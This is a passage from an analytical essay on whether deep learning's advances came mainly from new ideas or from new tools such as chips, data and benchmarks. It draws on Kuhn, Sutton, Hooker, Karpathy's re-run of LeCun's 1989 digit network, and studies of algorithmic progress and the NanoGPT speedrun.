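The *transformer*, which a team at Google published in 2017, drops the running summary. It turns each word into three lists of numbers, a query q, a key k and a value v. To update word i, it compares that word's query with the key of every word j that it is allowed to look at:

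sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the lists. It converts the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and uses the shares to take a weighted average of the values. This operation is *attention*. A pronoun, for example, can draw most of its new value from the noun it refers to, however far back that noun is.

No score depends on any other, and the whole text is available during training, so a chip can calculate all the scores in a layer as one large matrix multiplication, the operation graphics chips do best. A recurrent network needs a thousand consecutive steps to read a thousand words, while a transformer with twelve layers needs twelve. The drawback is that a thousand words have a million pairs to score, and doubling the length of the text quadruples that number. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) calls the transformer the ultimate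 winner of the graphics-chip era, and argues that massive parallelism hides how many examples it needs. The paper promotes a rival design, so its criticism may be too harsh, but the point about parallelism is widely accepted.

In the case of the transformer, the tool came first. Researchers had been training networks on graphics chips for a decade, and some had added attention to recurrent translation programs in 2014. The missing idea was a design for language that could make full use of the chips, which the transformer provided. It is hard to imagine anyone choosing that design in 1990, when its main advantage would have been worthless.

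After 2017 the scarce resources were compute and text, though an earlier idea had made text easier to use. Koch and Peterson credit Google researchers with showing in 2013 that networks can learn a great deal about language just by predicting words. This needs no human labels, so almost any document can serve as training data. In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a transformer more than ten times larger than any earlier network. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on the result, reports that most observers were surprised that increasing size still helped. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates that the transformer itself reduces the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 10 to 50, but only at large scale.

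The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate two claims that people made about such results. The weak version is that the error falls as a power of the compute C:

error = a · C^(−b)

The weak version of the scaling hypothesis is that a model's error falls as a power law in compute, with exponent b. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%. The strong version is that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as the error falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that only the weak version is falsifiable, because the strong one gives no prediction of which abilities will appear or when. Discovering the power law required large computers, and nobody had derived it from theory beforehand, so it was a tool-driven discovery in Dyson's sense.

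### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar model, R1, with an account of its methods, in January 2025. Both used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards instead of from correct examples. The model makes many attempts at a problem, such as a mathematics question with a known answer. A checking program rewards the attempts that end correctly, and training makes the text of those attempts more likely:

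w ← w + η · (R − R̄) · ∂ log p / ∂w

R is the reward for one attempt, R̄ is the average reward, and p is the probability that the model gave to the text it wrote. If an attempt does better than average, the update raises its probability.

Ronald Williams, one of the three who made backpropagation famous, published this type of rule in 1992, so the idea preceded the shift by about thirty years. The rule works only if the model already succeeds occasionally. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.6%, and training has almost no successes to reinforce. Models could not solve hard mathematics problems even occasionally until after the scaling of the early 2020s. The scarce tool in this shift was probably the large language model, the main result of the previous shift.

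The new models also changed what researchers meant by scaling. *Is AI progress slowing down?* describes a growing belief in the industry that training ever larger models had reached its limits and that progress would now come from using more computation on each answer. It quotes Ilya Sutskever, a member of the Toronto team and one of the best-known supporters of scaling, who said that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever". The essay calls it premature to declare the older kind of scaling dead.

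| Shift | Which came first | What was scarce | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, 1980s | Computers able to run small networks | A way to train hidden units | Beliefs about what networks can learn |
| Image recognition, 2012 | The network design | Fast chips and labelled photographs, then willingness to use them | The standard method, and faith in large datasets |
| Transformer, 2017 | Fast chips | A design for language that suits the chips, then compute | The standard design, and the scale of research |
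| Reasoning models, 2024 | The learning rule | Language models good enough to learn from their own attempts | How models are trained and where compute goes |

All four shifts needed both tools and ideas, but which of the two was scarce alternated from case to case, much as Dyson's later view would predict. Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, and the date of an idea depends on how broadly we describe it. For example, the idea of training a convolutional network with backpropagation dates from 1989, but the full recipe that won in 2012 was new that year.

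### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for the tool side is *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton (2019). He wrote that the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin.

His explanation is that the available computing power hardly changes during a typical research project, so the obvious way to get better results is to build in human knowledge of the problem. This works and is satisfying, but computing gets exponentially cheaper. If its cost halves every two years, a fixed budget buys 32 times as much after a decade. Programs full of human knowledge tend to be too complicated to benefit from the extra computing power, so simpler programs overtake them.

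Sutton's examples include chess, where IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions on special hardware. This dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two techniques that can make use of unlimited computation, and that researchers should stop building their own discoveries into machines.

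Some later work supports Sutton. *Bitter lesson*, an encyclopedia entry, cites a study of twenty years of papers from a leading computer vision conference, which found "a strong adherence" to the principles of his essay. It also cites reinforcement learning experiments in which general techniques for stabilising training did much better than techniques specific to that field. The experiments are better evidence, because the conference papers can show only that researchers came to agree with Sutton, and they may have done so because his view was fashionable.

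But search and learning are ideas. Cheap computing determined which ideas won, and people still had to invent self-play, convolution and attention. Sutton grants that modern vision networks keep convolution, which relies on the human knowledge that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. His lesson is about the kind of idea that lasts, so good ideas could still be rare even if he is right. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* fits this reading, since it attributes most of the last decade's efficiency gains in pretraining to methods whose benefit grows with compute.

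Practitioners add that scaling is not as simple as Sutton makes it sound. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a blog post that draws on experience of training models, accepts that bigger models with more compute get better "at some level", but says it is not that easy in practice. DeepSeek's researchers tried the kind of tree search that had worked so well in Go, but reported that they could not get it to scale for language. Sutton's list included search, but did not specify which forms of search or learning would work.

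Sutton also chose his examples after their outcomes were known. A fair test would include general methods that used a lot of computation and still failed, and his essay has none.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker argues that an idea can win because it suits the hardware and software available at the time, even if it is not better than the alternatives. She calls this the *hardware lottery*. Sutton, by contrast, thinks that the winning ideas deserve to win because they make the best use of computation, which keeps getting cheaper.

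In "The Hardware Lottery", Sara Hooker traces machine learning researchers' neglect of hardware to the decades after 1970. General-purpose processors improved so predictably that designing anything else was a poor investment, since a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two or three years to develop. Researchers reasonably came to treat hardware as fixed, and forgot how much it influenced which of their ideas worked. Her main example is deep networks, which were not generally accepted until three decades after their basic algorithms were developed. She attributes their eventual acceptance to a fluke, because the graphics chips that made them practical had been designed for games and films.

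If unsuitable hardware once held back neural networks, it may be holding back another idea now. Hooker's candidate is the *capsule network*, a 2017 design meant to help vision programs handle rotated objects and the way parts make up a whole. Its operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips specialised for matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about language models. Chip makers now optimise for transformers, which could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, a method that refines a whole passage in several steps instead of writing it word by word.

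An obvious reply is that researchers influence hardware too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) cites Kuhn's view that the reigning paradigm shapes the development of new tools, and urges researchers to write algorithms for chips that do not exist yet, partly to create a market for them. Dotan and Milli describe how, once many people were committed to deep learning, Google and Facebook built free software that made networks easy to program, and chip companies designed and advertised products for training them. This reply is much stronger for the years after 2012, because neural network researchers had no such influence before then.

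A more basic difficulty is that "not because it is superior" requires a standard of superiority that ignores hardware, yet performing well on chips people can afford is a real merit. Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks may have failed because of the chips, or they may not have been a very good idea. Researchers could eventually make the comparison for neural networks, so her historical example is much more convincing than her current one.

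Hooker has also become a leading sceptic about scale. In 2020 she pointed out that nearly doubling the parameters of one vision network, from 21.8 to 41.1 million, had raised its accuracy only from 78.8% to 80%, and she compared pursuing human-like intelligence through size to building "a ladder to the moon". Hooker (2024) asked again whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. In her more recent essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. As evidence she cites small models that beat much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama-3, which has 8 billion parameters and outperforms the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, summarises another of her points, that scaling laws reliably predict only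 pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts unseen text), not how well it will do at useful tasks.

The comparison with Falcon is less dramatic than it looks. Llama-3 has less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters, but it was trained on about 15 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words), against Falcon's 3.5 trillion. Multiplying tokens by parameters gives Llama-3 about a fifth of Falcon's training compute. That fivefold reduction still shows that better data and methods matter a great deal. But Llama-3 was also the newer model, and a fair test of scale would compare a small and a large model built with the same methods. Models trained with far more compute since 2020 have also been much more capable, so her early suggestion that returns were running out was premature.

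### Benchmarks as instruments

The sociologists Koch and Peterson think the decisive tool was a scoring system, not a chip or a dataset. They interviewed 45 people, including officials who had introduced the system, and also drew on archives and an analysis of 90,000 papers.

In their account, AI before the late 1980s was a "protoscience". Researchers could not agree on what intelligence was, or whether a good theory should resemble the brain, the mind or a system of logic. They demonstrated their programs on toy problems, such as stacking imaginary blocks, which did not show which approach was better. The main American funder, the defence research agency DARPA, gave large grants to a few leaders and asked for little in return. One official judged the work partly by how nervous the speakers looked at meetings.

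The *expert systems* of the 1980s, programs that reasoned from thousands of hand-written rules, failed. They did well on narrow tasks but made absurd mistakes outside them. One medical program diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had written a rule linking the disease to the patient's sex. Companies collapsed, and most of the funding disappeared.

DARPA had meanwhile found a cheaper way to tell whether it was getting its money's worth. In 1985 a programme manager, Allen Sears, proposed a competition in which every team would transcribe the same unseen recordings, and whoever got the most words right would receive the grant. The first contest, in 1987, set a rule-based program from Carnegie Mellon University against a *hidden Markov model*, which estimates from data how likely each sound is to follow another. The statistical program won narrowly,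 and in a larger contest the next year it won easily. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". (Sutton places the victory of these models in a DARPA competition of the 1970s, more than a decade earlier, which suggests how much such histories depend on which contest one regards as decisive.)

Benchmarks then spread to translation, document search and vision. Researchers who disagreed about everything else could all accept the results, and they took a large jump in the score as a sign that something important had happened. According to Koch and Peterson, the field also gave up a way of crediting methods that learned from little data. Early machine learning papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, but tables of accuracy alone largely replaced these plots. Later, when bigger networks reliably scored higher, researchers had little reason to try anything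 else. Koch and Peterson call the result a *monoculture*. They argue that deep learning took over because it could use chips and data better than its rivals, not because of any major intellectual advance.

This account explains well why the 2012 result converted people so quickly, but it explains the monoculture less convincingly. Koch and Peterson's own evidence shows that benchmarks coexisted for about 25 years with a variety of roughly competitive methods, and that the variety shrank only when one method pulled ahead. Benchmarks may have been necessary for that method to take over, but they were already plentiful in 2012. A benchmark is also not purely a tool. *Position* (2026), a paper for a leading machine learning conference, argues that the field's central object should be an idea, which it defines broadly enough to include a hypothesis about how to evaluate learning systems. By that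 definition, the benchmark also began as an idea.

Dotan and Milli go further and argue that no benchmark can compare *model-types* neutrally, using that term for families such as neural networks or decision trees. Each model-type does best under different conditions, so the choice of benchmark partly determines which one wins. People committed to a model-type treat it much as Kuhn's scientists treat a paradigm. They try to extend it to new problems, and when it fails they blame a shortage of data or computing power rather than the model-type.

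Dotan and Milli use ImageNet as their example. Its older rival, the PASCAL contest, had 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010, while ImageNet had 1,000 categories and about 1.46 million images. Reviewers had doubted that such a large collection was useful when programs could not yet recognise one object well. Deep networks need a lot of data, so ImageNet suited them. Dotan and Milli conclude that the 2012 result changed the standard of success along with the leading method, as people came to think that progress should come from larger datasets and more computation. The compute used for the most notable networks had doubled about every two years before 2012, but afterwards it doubled about every three and a half months, or grew roughly elevenfold a year.

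That standard has social consequences. Expensive computing favours rich companies, large datasets can threaten privacy, and long training runs use a lot of energy. In their view, no experiment alone could show that deep learning is better, because someone who cares more about these problems than about accuracy could reasonably prefer another type of model. They compare this to the part of Kuhn's incommensurability that concerns standards, which does not require rival researchers to see different worlds or use words differently.

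Their argument is right about the choice of standards, but it understates how much the two sides shared. Every team in 2012 had accepted the same set of over a million photographs and the same measure of error before anyone knew who would win, and the losers had entered voluntarily. In the disputes Kuhn described, rivals often disagreed about whether the test was relevant.

### What the papers show

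Several researchers have tried to detect these shifts by counting or measuring papers, which at least reduces the influence of a few famous stories.

Cristianini (2014) used Kuhn's concepts to analyse the contents of the longest-running AI conference. He looked for changes in the success stories that a field holds up as examples, because these teach newcomers which questions and answers are appropriate. He concluded that the rise of data-driven methods was a paradigm shift in this sense. He later illustrated the change by observing that a product recommendation system now represents AI better than a theorem prover.

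In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) analysed citations. They collected 106,278 publications that mention terms such as "perceptron" or "deep learning" and 65,522 that mention terms such as "expert system" or "Prolog", then traced the ratio between the cited works of the two groups over time. They also mapped the hundred most cited authors in 27,656 publications that mention artificial intelligence, linking authors cited in the same papers. The map split into two clusters, which supports their picture of two rival communities. But the search terms make the split a little too neat. "Tree search" counts as symbolic, although the program that mastered Go combined it with neural networks.

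Word counts show a similar pattern. MIT Technology Review downloaded 16,625 abstracts, dated up to November 2018, from the AI section of a large online archive. It found a move from rules to machine learning around 2000, a rise of neural networks in the early 2010s, and growing interest in reinforcement learning after that. Koch and Peterson's own statistics, from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018, show that the number of deep learning papers rose steeply from 2013 while output on rival methods stayed flat. The older methods therefore lost share in a growing field, but researchers did not abandon them as chemists abandoned phlogiston.

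The most ambitious study is by Ntounis, Schwartzman and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Signatures of Conceptual Reorganization*. A language model turns each paper into a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. The researchers choose ten concepts, assign papers to them, and measure how far apart the concepts' centres are in each year. Then they delete all the papers on one concept and measure again. The difference, Δ, shows how much that concept contributed to the arrangement of the field. They compare its average before and after a given year:

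D = (Δ̄ after − Δ̄ before) / s

where s is the typical variation from year to year. A large D, positive or negative, means that the concept's role changed a lot.

For special relativity, the researchers' clearest case, D reached 7.61, six times the figure for the next concept. Deep learning also ranked first among the ten machine learning candidates, but its D had a magnitude of 3.13, barely ahead of graphical models and convex optimisation at 2.89. Attention ranked fourth, at 1.64. The researchers take this to mean that deep learning was a broad reorganisation involving many lines of work, and that attention was a more local change within it.

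That interpretation is plausible, but the numbers are fragile. Ntounis and colleagues repeated the analysis with five different language models, and deep learning came first with only two of them and attention with only one. The turning point for attention fell in 2012, five years before the transformer, and only 63 of 37,598 papers counted as about attention. When they shuffled the labels at random and searched all concepts and years, they found a peak at least as large as the real one 9% of the time for the deep learning papers and 97% of the time for the attention papers. For the Higgs mechanism in physics, a single misfiled paper had produced the largest D in the study.

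The method also measures when a community takes up an idea rather than when someone invents it. Einstein's 1905 paper did not qualify as a paper on special relativity because its vocabulary was too different from that of later work. The method is worse at detecting tools. One of the ten concepts in the relativity study was instrumentation, and no paper matched it closely enough to count. The method would barely detect a chip that every laboratory uses but few papers discuss, so a high rank for deep learning does not show that an idea was responsible.

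*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) looked directly at tools, examining 5,357 papers on language processing from 2020 to 2025, of which 111 had won awards. Papers that reported ten times as many graphics chips had about 1.7 times the odds of an award, which for a typical paper means a chance of about 3.5% instead of 2%. Using a newer generation of chip made no clear difference. The extra chips may not be the cause, since well-funded groups also attract strong researchers.

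### Which account fits deep learning?

Kuhn's model fits the end of symbolic AI best. Expert systems failed in ways their supporters could not fix, a rival was available, and the field adopted different successes as its models. But Koch and Peterson doubt that early AI had a shared paradigm to overthrow. The shift in 2012 did not follow a crisis, since competing methods in computer vision were still improving. Researchers also compared the old and new methods by the same error rate, much as Baird's chemists could analyse one piece of steel in two ways.

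Dyson's description of tool-driven revolutions fits what happened next. Faster chips and larger datasets produced results that researchers had not predicted from theory and still struggle to explain. According to classical statistics, for example, a model with too many parameters would memorise its examples and fail on new ones, yet enormous networks often do better than small ones. In 2017 the prize-winning researchers Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared the field to alchemy. LeCun objected that refusing to use methods because nobody understands them is like looking for lost keys only under the street light. But the transformer does not fit Dyson's category, because it was an idea about how to use a tool that everyone already had.

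Deep learning meets many of the criteria for a Hacking-type revolution, especially outside AI. It has spread to many sciences, moved much of the research into company laboratories, and encouraged scientists to accept accurate predictions without an explanation. AlphaFold's protein structures are the standard example. Koch and Peterson expect other fields to adopt benchmarks along with deep learning, because a benchmark is often the only way to check a model that nobody can interpret. Deep learning may be a new style of reasoning, but I lean toward seeing it as a very powerful version of the statistical style.

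Galison's "brick wall" model, in which theory, experiment and instruments change abruptly at different times, best explains how the change happened. The parts of deep learning also arrived at different times. The training algorithm was in place by 1986, benchmarks by 1987, convolutional networks by 1989, fast chips by about 2007 and the large dataset by 2009. The people who developed each part mostly had other purposes, such as selling video games or justifying a defence budget. Benchmarks also worked like one of Galison's "trading zones", because the linguists and statisticians in DARPA's contests could agree on how many words a program got right without ever agreeing on what it means to understand speech.

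Galison's model has the same weakness here as in physics, because staggered dates are easy to find in any long history and the model does not predict which part will be missing next. Histories alone also cannot settle how much each part contributed. Koch and Peterson can say that LeCun's 1989 design needed only better chips and more data, and others can answer that it needed the small ideas of the following twenty years, but a history cannot show how the design would have performed with the later chips and data but without those ideas.

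## Re-running old methods with new tools

Machine learning researchers can vary tools and ideas separately and measure the effect of each. Historians cannot, because they have no way to see what Carnot would have written in a France without steam engines. A learning method can still be run decades later, and its performance can be expressed as a number. A researcher can therefore train an old design on modern data, or a modern design with only the data and compute available when the old one was introduced, and score them on the same test.

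A full comparison tests the old method with old tools, the old method with new tools, the new method with old tools, and the new method with new tools. The historical record usually includes only the first and last combinations, because methods and tools improved at the same time. Researchers can test the other two by experiment. Such experiments measure how much each change adds to a score, but they cannot show whether anyone would have thought of the new method without the new tools.

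### A digit recogniser from 1989

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the convolutional network that LeCun had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postal codes. The network had 9,760 parameters and was trained on 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels, both tiny numbers by modern standards. Training took three days on the original workstation and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster. A modern graphics chip was slower than the laptop because the network was small and processed one image at a time during training.

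The copy was not exact. The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from a larger, later collection to the old size. He also had to guess how LeCun's team had chosen the starting weights and connected two of the layers. His copy misread 4.09% of 2,007 test digits, while the 1989 paper reported an error rate of 5.00%.

Karpathy then kept the small dataset and added later methods one at a time. He replaced the loss formula with the one researchers now use for sorting things into categories. He changed the *optimiser*, the rule that turns the slope of the loss into a step for each parameter. He shifted the training images by up to one pixel at random, so that the network rarely trained on exactly the same image twice. Finally, he added *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen units during training to keep the network's output from depending too heavily on any of them,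 and switched to the simpler unit function that the Toronto team used in 2012. Separately, he tried a training set about seven times as large.

| Training images | Method | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 7,291 | Karpathy's copy of the 1989 network | 4.09% |
| 7,291 | Add the modern loss | 4.38% |
| 7,291 | Add the modern optimiser | 3.59% |
| 7,291 | Add shifted images and train for longer | 2.19% |
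| 7,291 | Add dropout and the simpler unit function, and train for longer | 1.59% |
| 50,000 | The 1989 method, trained for longer | 2.74% |
| 50,000 | All the later methods | 1.25% |

The first change, a modern loss, made the test error slightly worse. The network now got every training image right, which meant it was memorising them. The later changes helped mostly by making memorisation harder. Anyone who had tested the modern loss alone would have concluded it was a bad idea.

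Together, the later methods removed about 60% of the errors, while the larger dataset alone removed a third. The improved recipe took nearly four times as long to train, so it would have needed almost twelve days on the 1989 workstation. That would have been inconvenient but possible, so researchers in 1989 seem to have lacked the ideas rather than the computing power, at least for reading digits.

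But slow computers may partly explain why these ideas were scarce. Karpathy knew in advance which ideas had worked for other people, and he could test each one in minutes. A researcher in 1989 would have needed eight months to try twenty ideas on one machine, at twelve days each.

The result also has limits as a measurement. The difference between 1.59% and 1.25% is about eight misclassified digits, which could easily be chance. Karpathy left out many well-known later ideas because they matter only in much larger networks. A miniature transformer for images could not match the old convolutional design. He ran out of easy improvements and concluded that, in 1989, he would eventually have needed a bigger computer.

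### Dividing the credit

An example with invented error rates shows why four results are often not enough to tell how much of an improvement came from the method and how much from the tools.

| | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| New method | 4.0% | 1.0% |

The total improvement is 4 percentage points. If the new method comes first, it lowers the error from 5.0% to 4.0% and gets credit for 1 point, which leaves 3 points for the tools. If the tools come first, they get credit for 1.5 points, and the method then lowers the error from 3.5% to 1.0% and gets credit for 2.5. The method's share of the credit is either a quarter or well over half, depending on the order, even though nobody disputes the four results.

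One solution is to average over both orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value. This gives the method 1.75 points and the tools 2.25, which add up to the right total. Alone, the method is worth 1 point and the tools 1.5, so if they acted independently, the combined error would be 2.5%. It is actually 1.0%. The extra 1.5 points appear only when the method and the tools are used together, and averaging gives half to each. That equal split is a convention, because there is no unique way to divide credit between changes that interact.

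The order in which a method and its tools appear can determine which one we credit, without our noticing. The design that won the 2012 image-recognition contest was older than the chips and photographs it used, so a historian who works forward from 1989 sees the design achieve little and the tools achieve a lot. If the chips and photographs had come first, the same four numbers would have made the design look like the breakthrough.

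Karpathy's experiment also shows an interaction, but in the opposite direction. The later methods improved the result by 2.50 points with the small dataset and only 1.49 with the large one. The extra data improved it by 1.35 points with the old methods and 0.34 with the new. The idea and the tool had partly the same effect, because shifting images by a pixel is an easy way to imitate collecting more of them. Real extra images therefore add less afterwards. On average, the methods improved the result by about 2.0 points and the data by about 0.8.

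### Recurrent networks and transformers

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) reports a similar test for language models. An earlier study had estimated that better methods reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which methods were responsible.

The researchers began with *ablations*, in which they replaced one component of a small modern transformer (3.6 million parameters) with an older or simpler version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components made little difference. The largest gain came from a change in how and where the network rescales the numbers passing through it, which reduced the compute by a factor of 1.87. A modern optimiser reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and a better way of marking the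 positions of words by 1.44. The schedules they compared for shrinking the training steps differed by less than 5% in the compute needed.

These savings did not multiply as expected. When the team reversed four of the changes at once, multiplying the individual results gave an expected factor of 3.55, but the measured factor was only 1.33, or 2.7 by another measure. For the whole change from an older recurrent network to the modern transformer, the expected factor was 21.7 and the measured factor was 7.9.

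Gundlach and colleagues use the analogy of a Ford Model T engine, which might run worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Removing one part at a time therefore exaggerates how much each part contributed. The same problem affects any argument that something was necessary because a modern system fails without it.

The team's second experiment compared designs at several scales. The old design was a recurrent network called the LSTM (long short-term memory). The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers with between about 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute C:

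loss = 1.9 + A · C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponent α measures how quickly the rest falls, and was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

The difference looks small, but it means that the transformer's advantage keeps growing. Suppose an LSTM uses compute C. Setting the two curves equal shows that a transformer needs an amount proportional to C^(0.067/0.093) for the same loss, so the saving grows as

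C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. To reach a fairly high loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a loss of 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. At the compute levels of leading models in 2017, the estimated ratio is about 77.

A *scale-dependent improvement* is a change of method whose benefit grows with the amount of compute used. Most of the other changes were not scale-dependent. When the team reversed the main post-2017 improvements to the transformer, the exponent fell only slightly, to 0.089.

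Gundlach's team identified one other scale-dependent improvement, a better balance between parameters and training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI had recommended using most additional compute to add parameters. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that parameters and training text should grow at the same rate. Using DeepMind's formula, Gundlach's team calculated that correcting the balance reduced the compute needed at the scale of 2023's models by a factor of 3.7.

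Extrapolated to that scale, the improvements combine to a factor of about 3,360. Switching from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, the better balance contributes 3.7, and everything else contributes about 2.6. Because these factors multiply, the team used logarithms to divide up the total, and attributed 88% of it to the first two improvements, which depend on scale.

The improvements help much less at small scales. At 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, which is tiny by today's standards, all the improvements together might reduce the computation needed by a factor of only 20, less than the factor of 32 that a decade of steadily cheaper chips can bring. A researcher still working at the small scale of an earlier period would thus have gained less from new ideas than from cheaper chips.

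The exact numbers are uncertain. The experiments ran for three days on eight graphics chips, and the extrapolation covers roughly a hundred-thousandfold increase in compute. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives a total from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent improvements account for most of the total in every case, so that conclusion is much more reliable than the figure of 3,360.

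It is also unclear what counts as a fair re-run of the old method. The team gave its LSTM a modern optimiser and removed the dropout that earlier researchers recommended, which lowered its loss from 6.5 to 5.9. These changes were fair to the design, but people didn't train LSTMs that way at the time. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues admit that better settings might narrow the gap. But the comparison may also understate the transformer's practical advantage, because it counts arithmetic operations and ignores how well they run in parallel.

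Scale dependence makes the credit problem worse. How much the transformer improves efficiency depends on how much compute it is used with, so the gain was a factor of 7.9 in one experiment and 29 in another. The researchers show how this can distort measured progress with a series of ever larger transformers that use *mixture of experts*, a design in which only some of the parameters work on each word. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but only because the models use more compute each year. It does not grow at all when measured against ordinary transformers, because the design always saves the same factor of 2.

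Compute also affects which ideas people discover. An improvement that depends on scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, or even do harm, so a laboratory could try it, reasonably give up, and miss the idea because it had too little compute.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun is a different kind of test, in which researchers hold the hardware fixed and change the methods. It grew out of an effort to re-create GPT-2, the language model OpenAI published in 2019.

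Karpathy re-ran an old method with new tools in 2024, when he trained a model comparable to the largest version of GPT-2 for $672. The original cost roughly $43,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach divides the drop in cost into three factors. Chips had become about ten times cheaper for the same amount of arithmetic, and better use of better data reduced the arithmetic needed by a factor of about three. He attributes the remaining factor of a little over two to software that keeps the chips busier. That last factor could be negligible or fairly large, because the cost and training details of the original are so uncertain.

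The researcher Keller Jordan started the speedrun in May 2024. Contestants train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on the same collection of web text and with eight graphics chips of the same type. The winner is whoever reaches a loss of 3.28 fastest. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 4%. Each record builds on the code of the one before, and everyone can see what changed.

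The speedrun's time fell from 45 minutes to 86 seconds by March 2026, over 77 records set by 36 contributors. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed these records. An analyst there used an AI model to help classify each one by how original it was and where its main idea came from. Techniques taken directly from a paper or software library made training 6.7 times faster, and adaptations of existing techniques made it a further 3.0 times faster. Ideas invented for the speedrun contributed a factor of only 1.6, but they became more common, rising from one of the first 20 records to a third of the later ones.

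That one early invention was Muon, an optimiser and the only record that METR classed as a breakthrough. The weights between two layers form a table, or matrix, and so do the changes that training wants to make to them. Any such matrix G can be written as

G = U S Vᵀ

where U and V describe directions of change and S says how large each one is. An ordinary step moves the weights along G, so a few large directions dominate. Muon sets all the sizes to 1 and moves along UVᵀ, which gives the weaker directions an equal chance to contribute. An exact calculation would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, which graphics chips do very quickly. Developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it.

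Muon is an idea, but like the transformer, it also suits the available chips well. Other records came from better tools. One contributor, for example, made training about 30% faster, mainly by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software feature for computing attention efficiently.

The contest records listed in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) show that ideas and tools can produce similar gains. Paired Head Attention, a new form of attention invented for the contest, cut the time by 3.1%. Upgrading the standard software library had earlier cut it by 2.4%.

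According to a record-setter's rough estimates in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, ten machine learning ideas saved 19 seconds over one stretch of 2025, and six engineering changes saved 9. Gundlach attributes an even larger share of the speed-up over the whole contest to ideas. He had AI models estimate how much arithmetic each record used, and found that nearly all the speed-up came from doing less arithmetic. Running the same arithmetic faster contributed a factor of only about 1.1. One reason is that the starting program was already highly optimised, so engineers had less left to improve.

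These shares depend on the order in which the changes were made, as in the two-by-two example. Each record shows what a change added to all the earlier ones, and nobody has re-run the contest in a different order. Muon came third, so we know how much it helped in 2024 but not what it would have added to the program of 2026. The rules also require everybody to use the same eight chips, so the shares don't include any gains from better chips.

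The largest recent improvement came from a tool already present in the fixed hardware. On October 28, 2026, Herman Brunborg described a new record of 6.7 seconds, down from 39.9. The machine's main processors had been mostly idle while the graphics chips did the training. Brunborg used them to build a huge table of which tokens follow each short sequence in a collection of 37 billion tokens. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The record cut the time by 83%, slightly more than all the previous records since January 2025 combined.

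Language researchers were counting which words follow which long before neural networks became standard. Combining this technique with a neural network was new, and so was finding spare processors to do the counting, so the record doesn't clearly support either side of the debate. The result may also be specific to the contest rather than true of language models in general. Passages from *Moby-Dick* and the Bible appear in the test text and a few times in the hint collection, and the hints lower the loss on such passages to almost zero. Brunborg says that most of the gain comes from ordinary phrases, but a table that helps a very small model may be less useful to a large one that has already learned those phrases.

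This is a general weakness of the speedrun as evidence. Jordan has warned that some of the techniques are unlikely to work at larger scales, and Gundlach suspects that contestants have tuned their programs to this particular test. The techniques do seem to work on moderately larger models, since gains were similar for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. But Gundlach found no clear example among them of an improvement that depends strongly on scale. His own experiments suggest that such improvements account for most of the progress in large models, but a contest that lasts a few minutes on eight chips is poorly suited to finding them.

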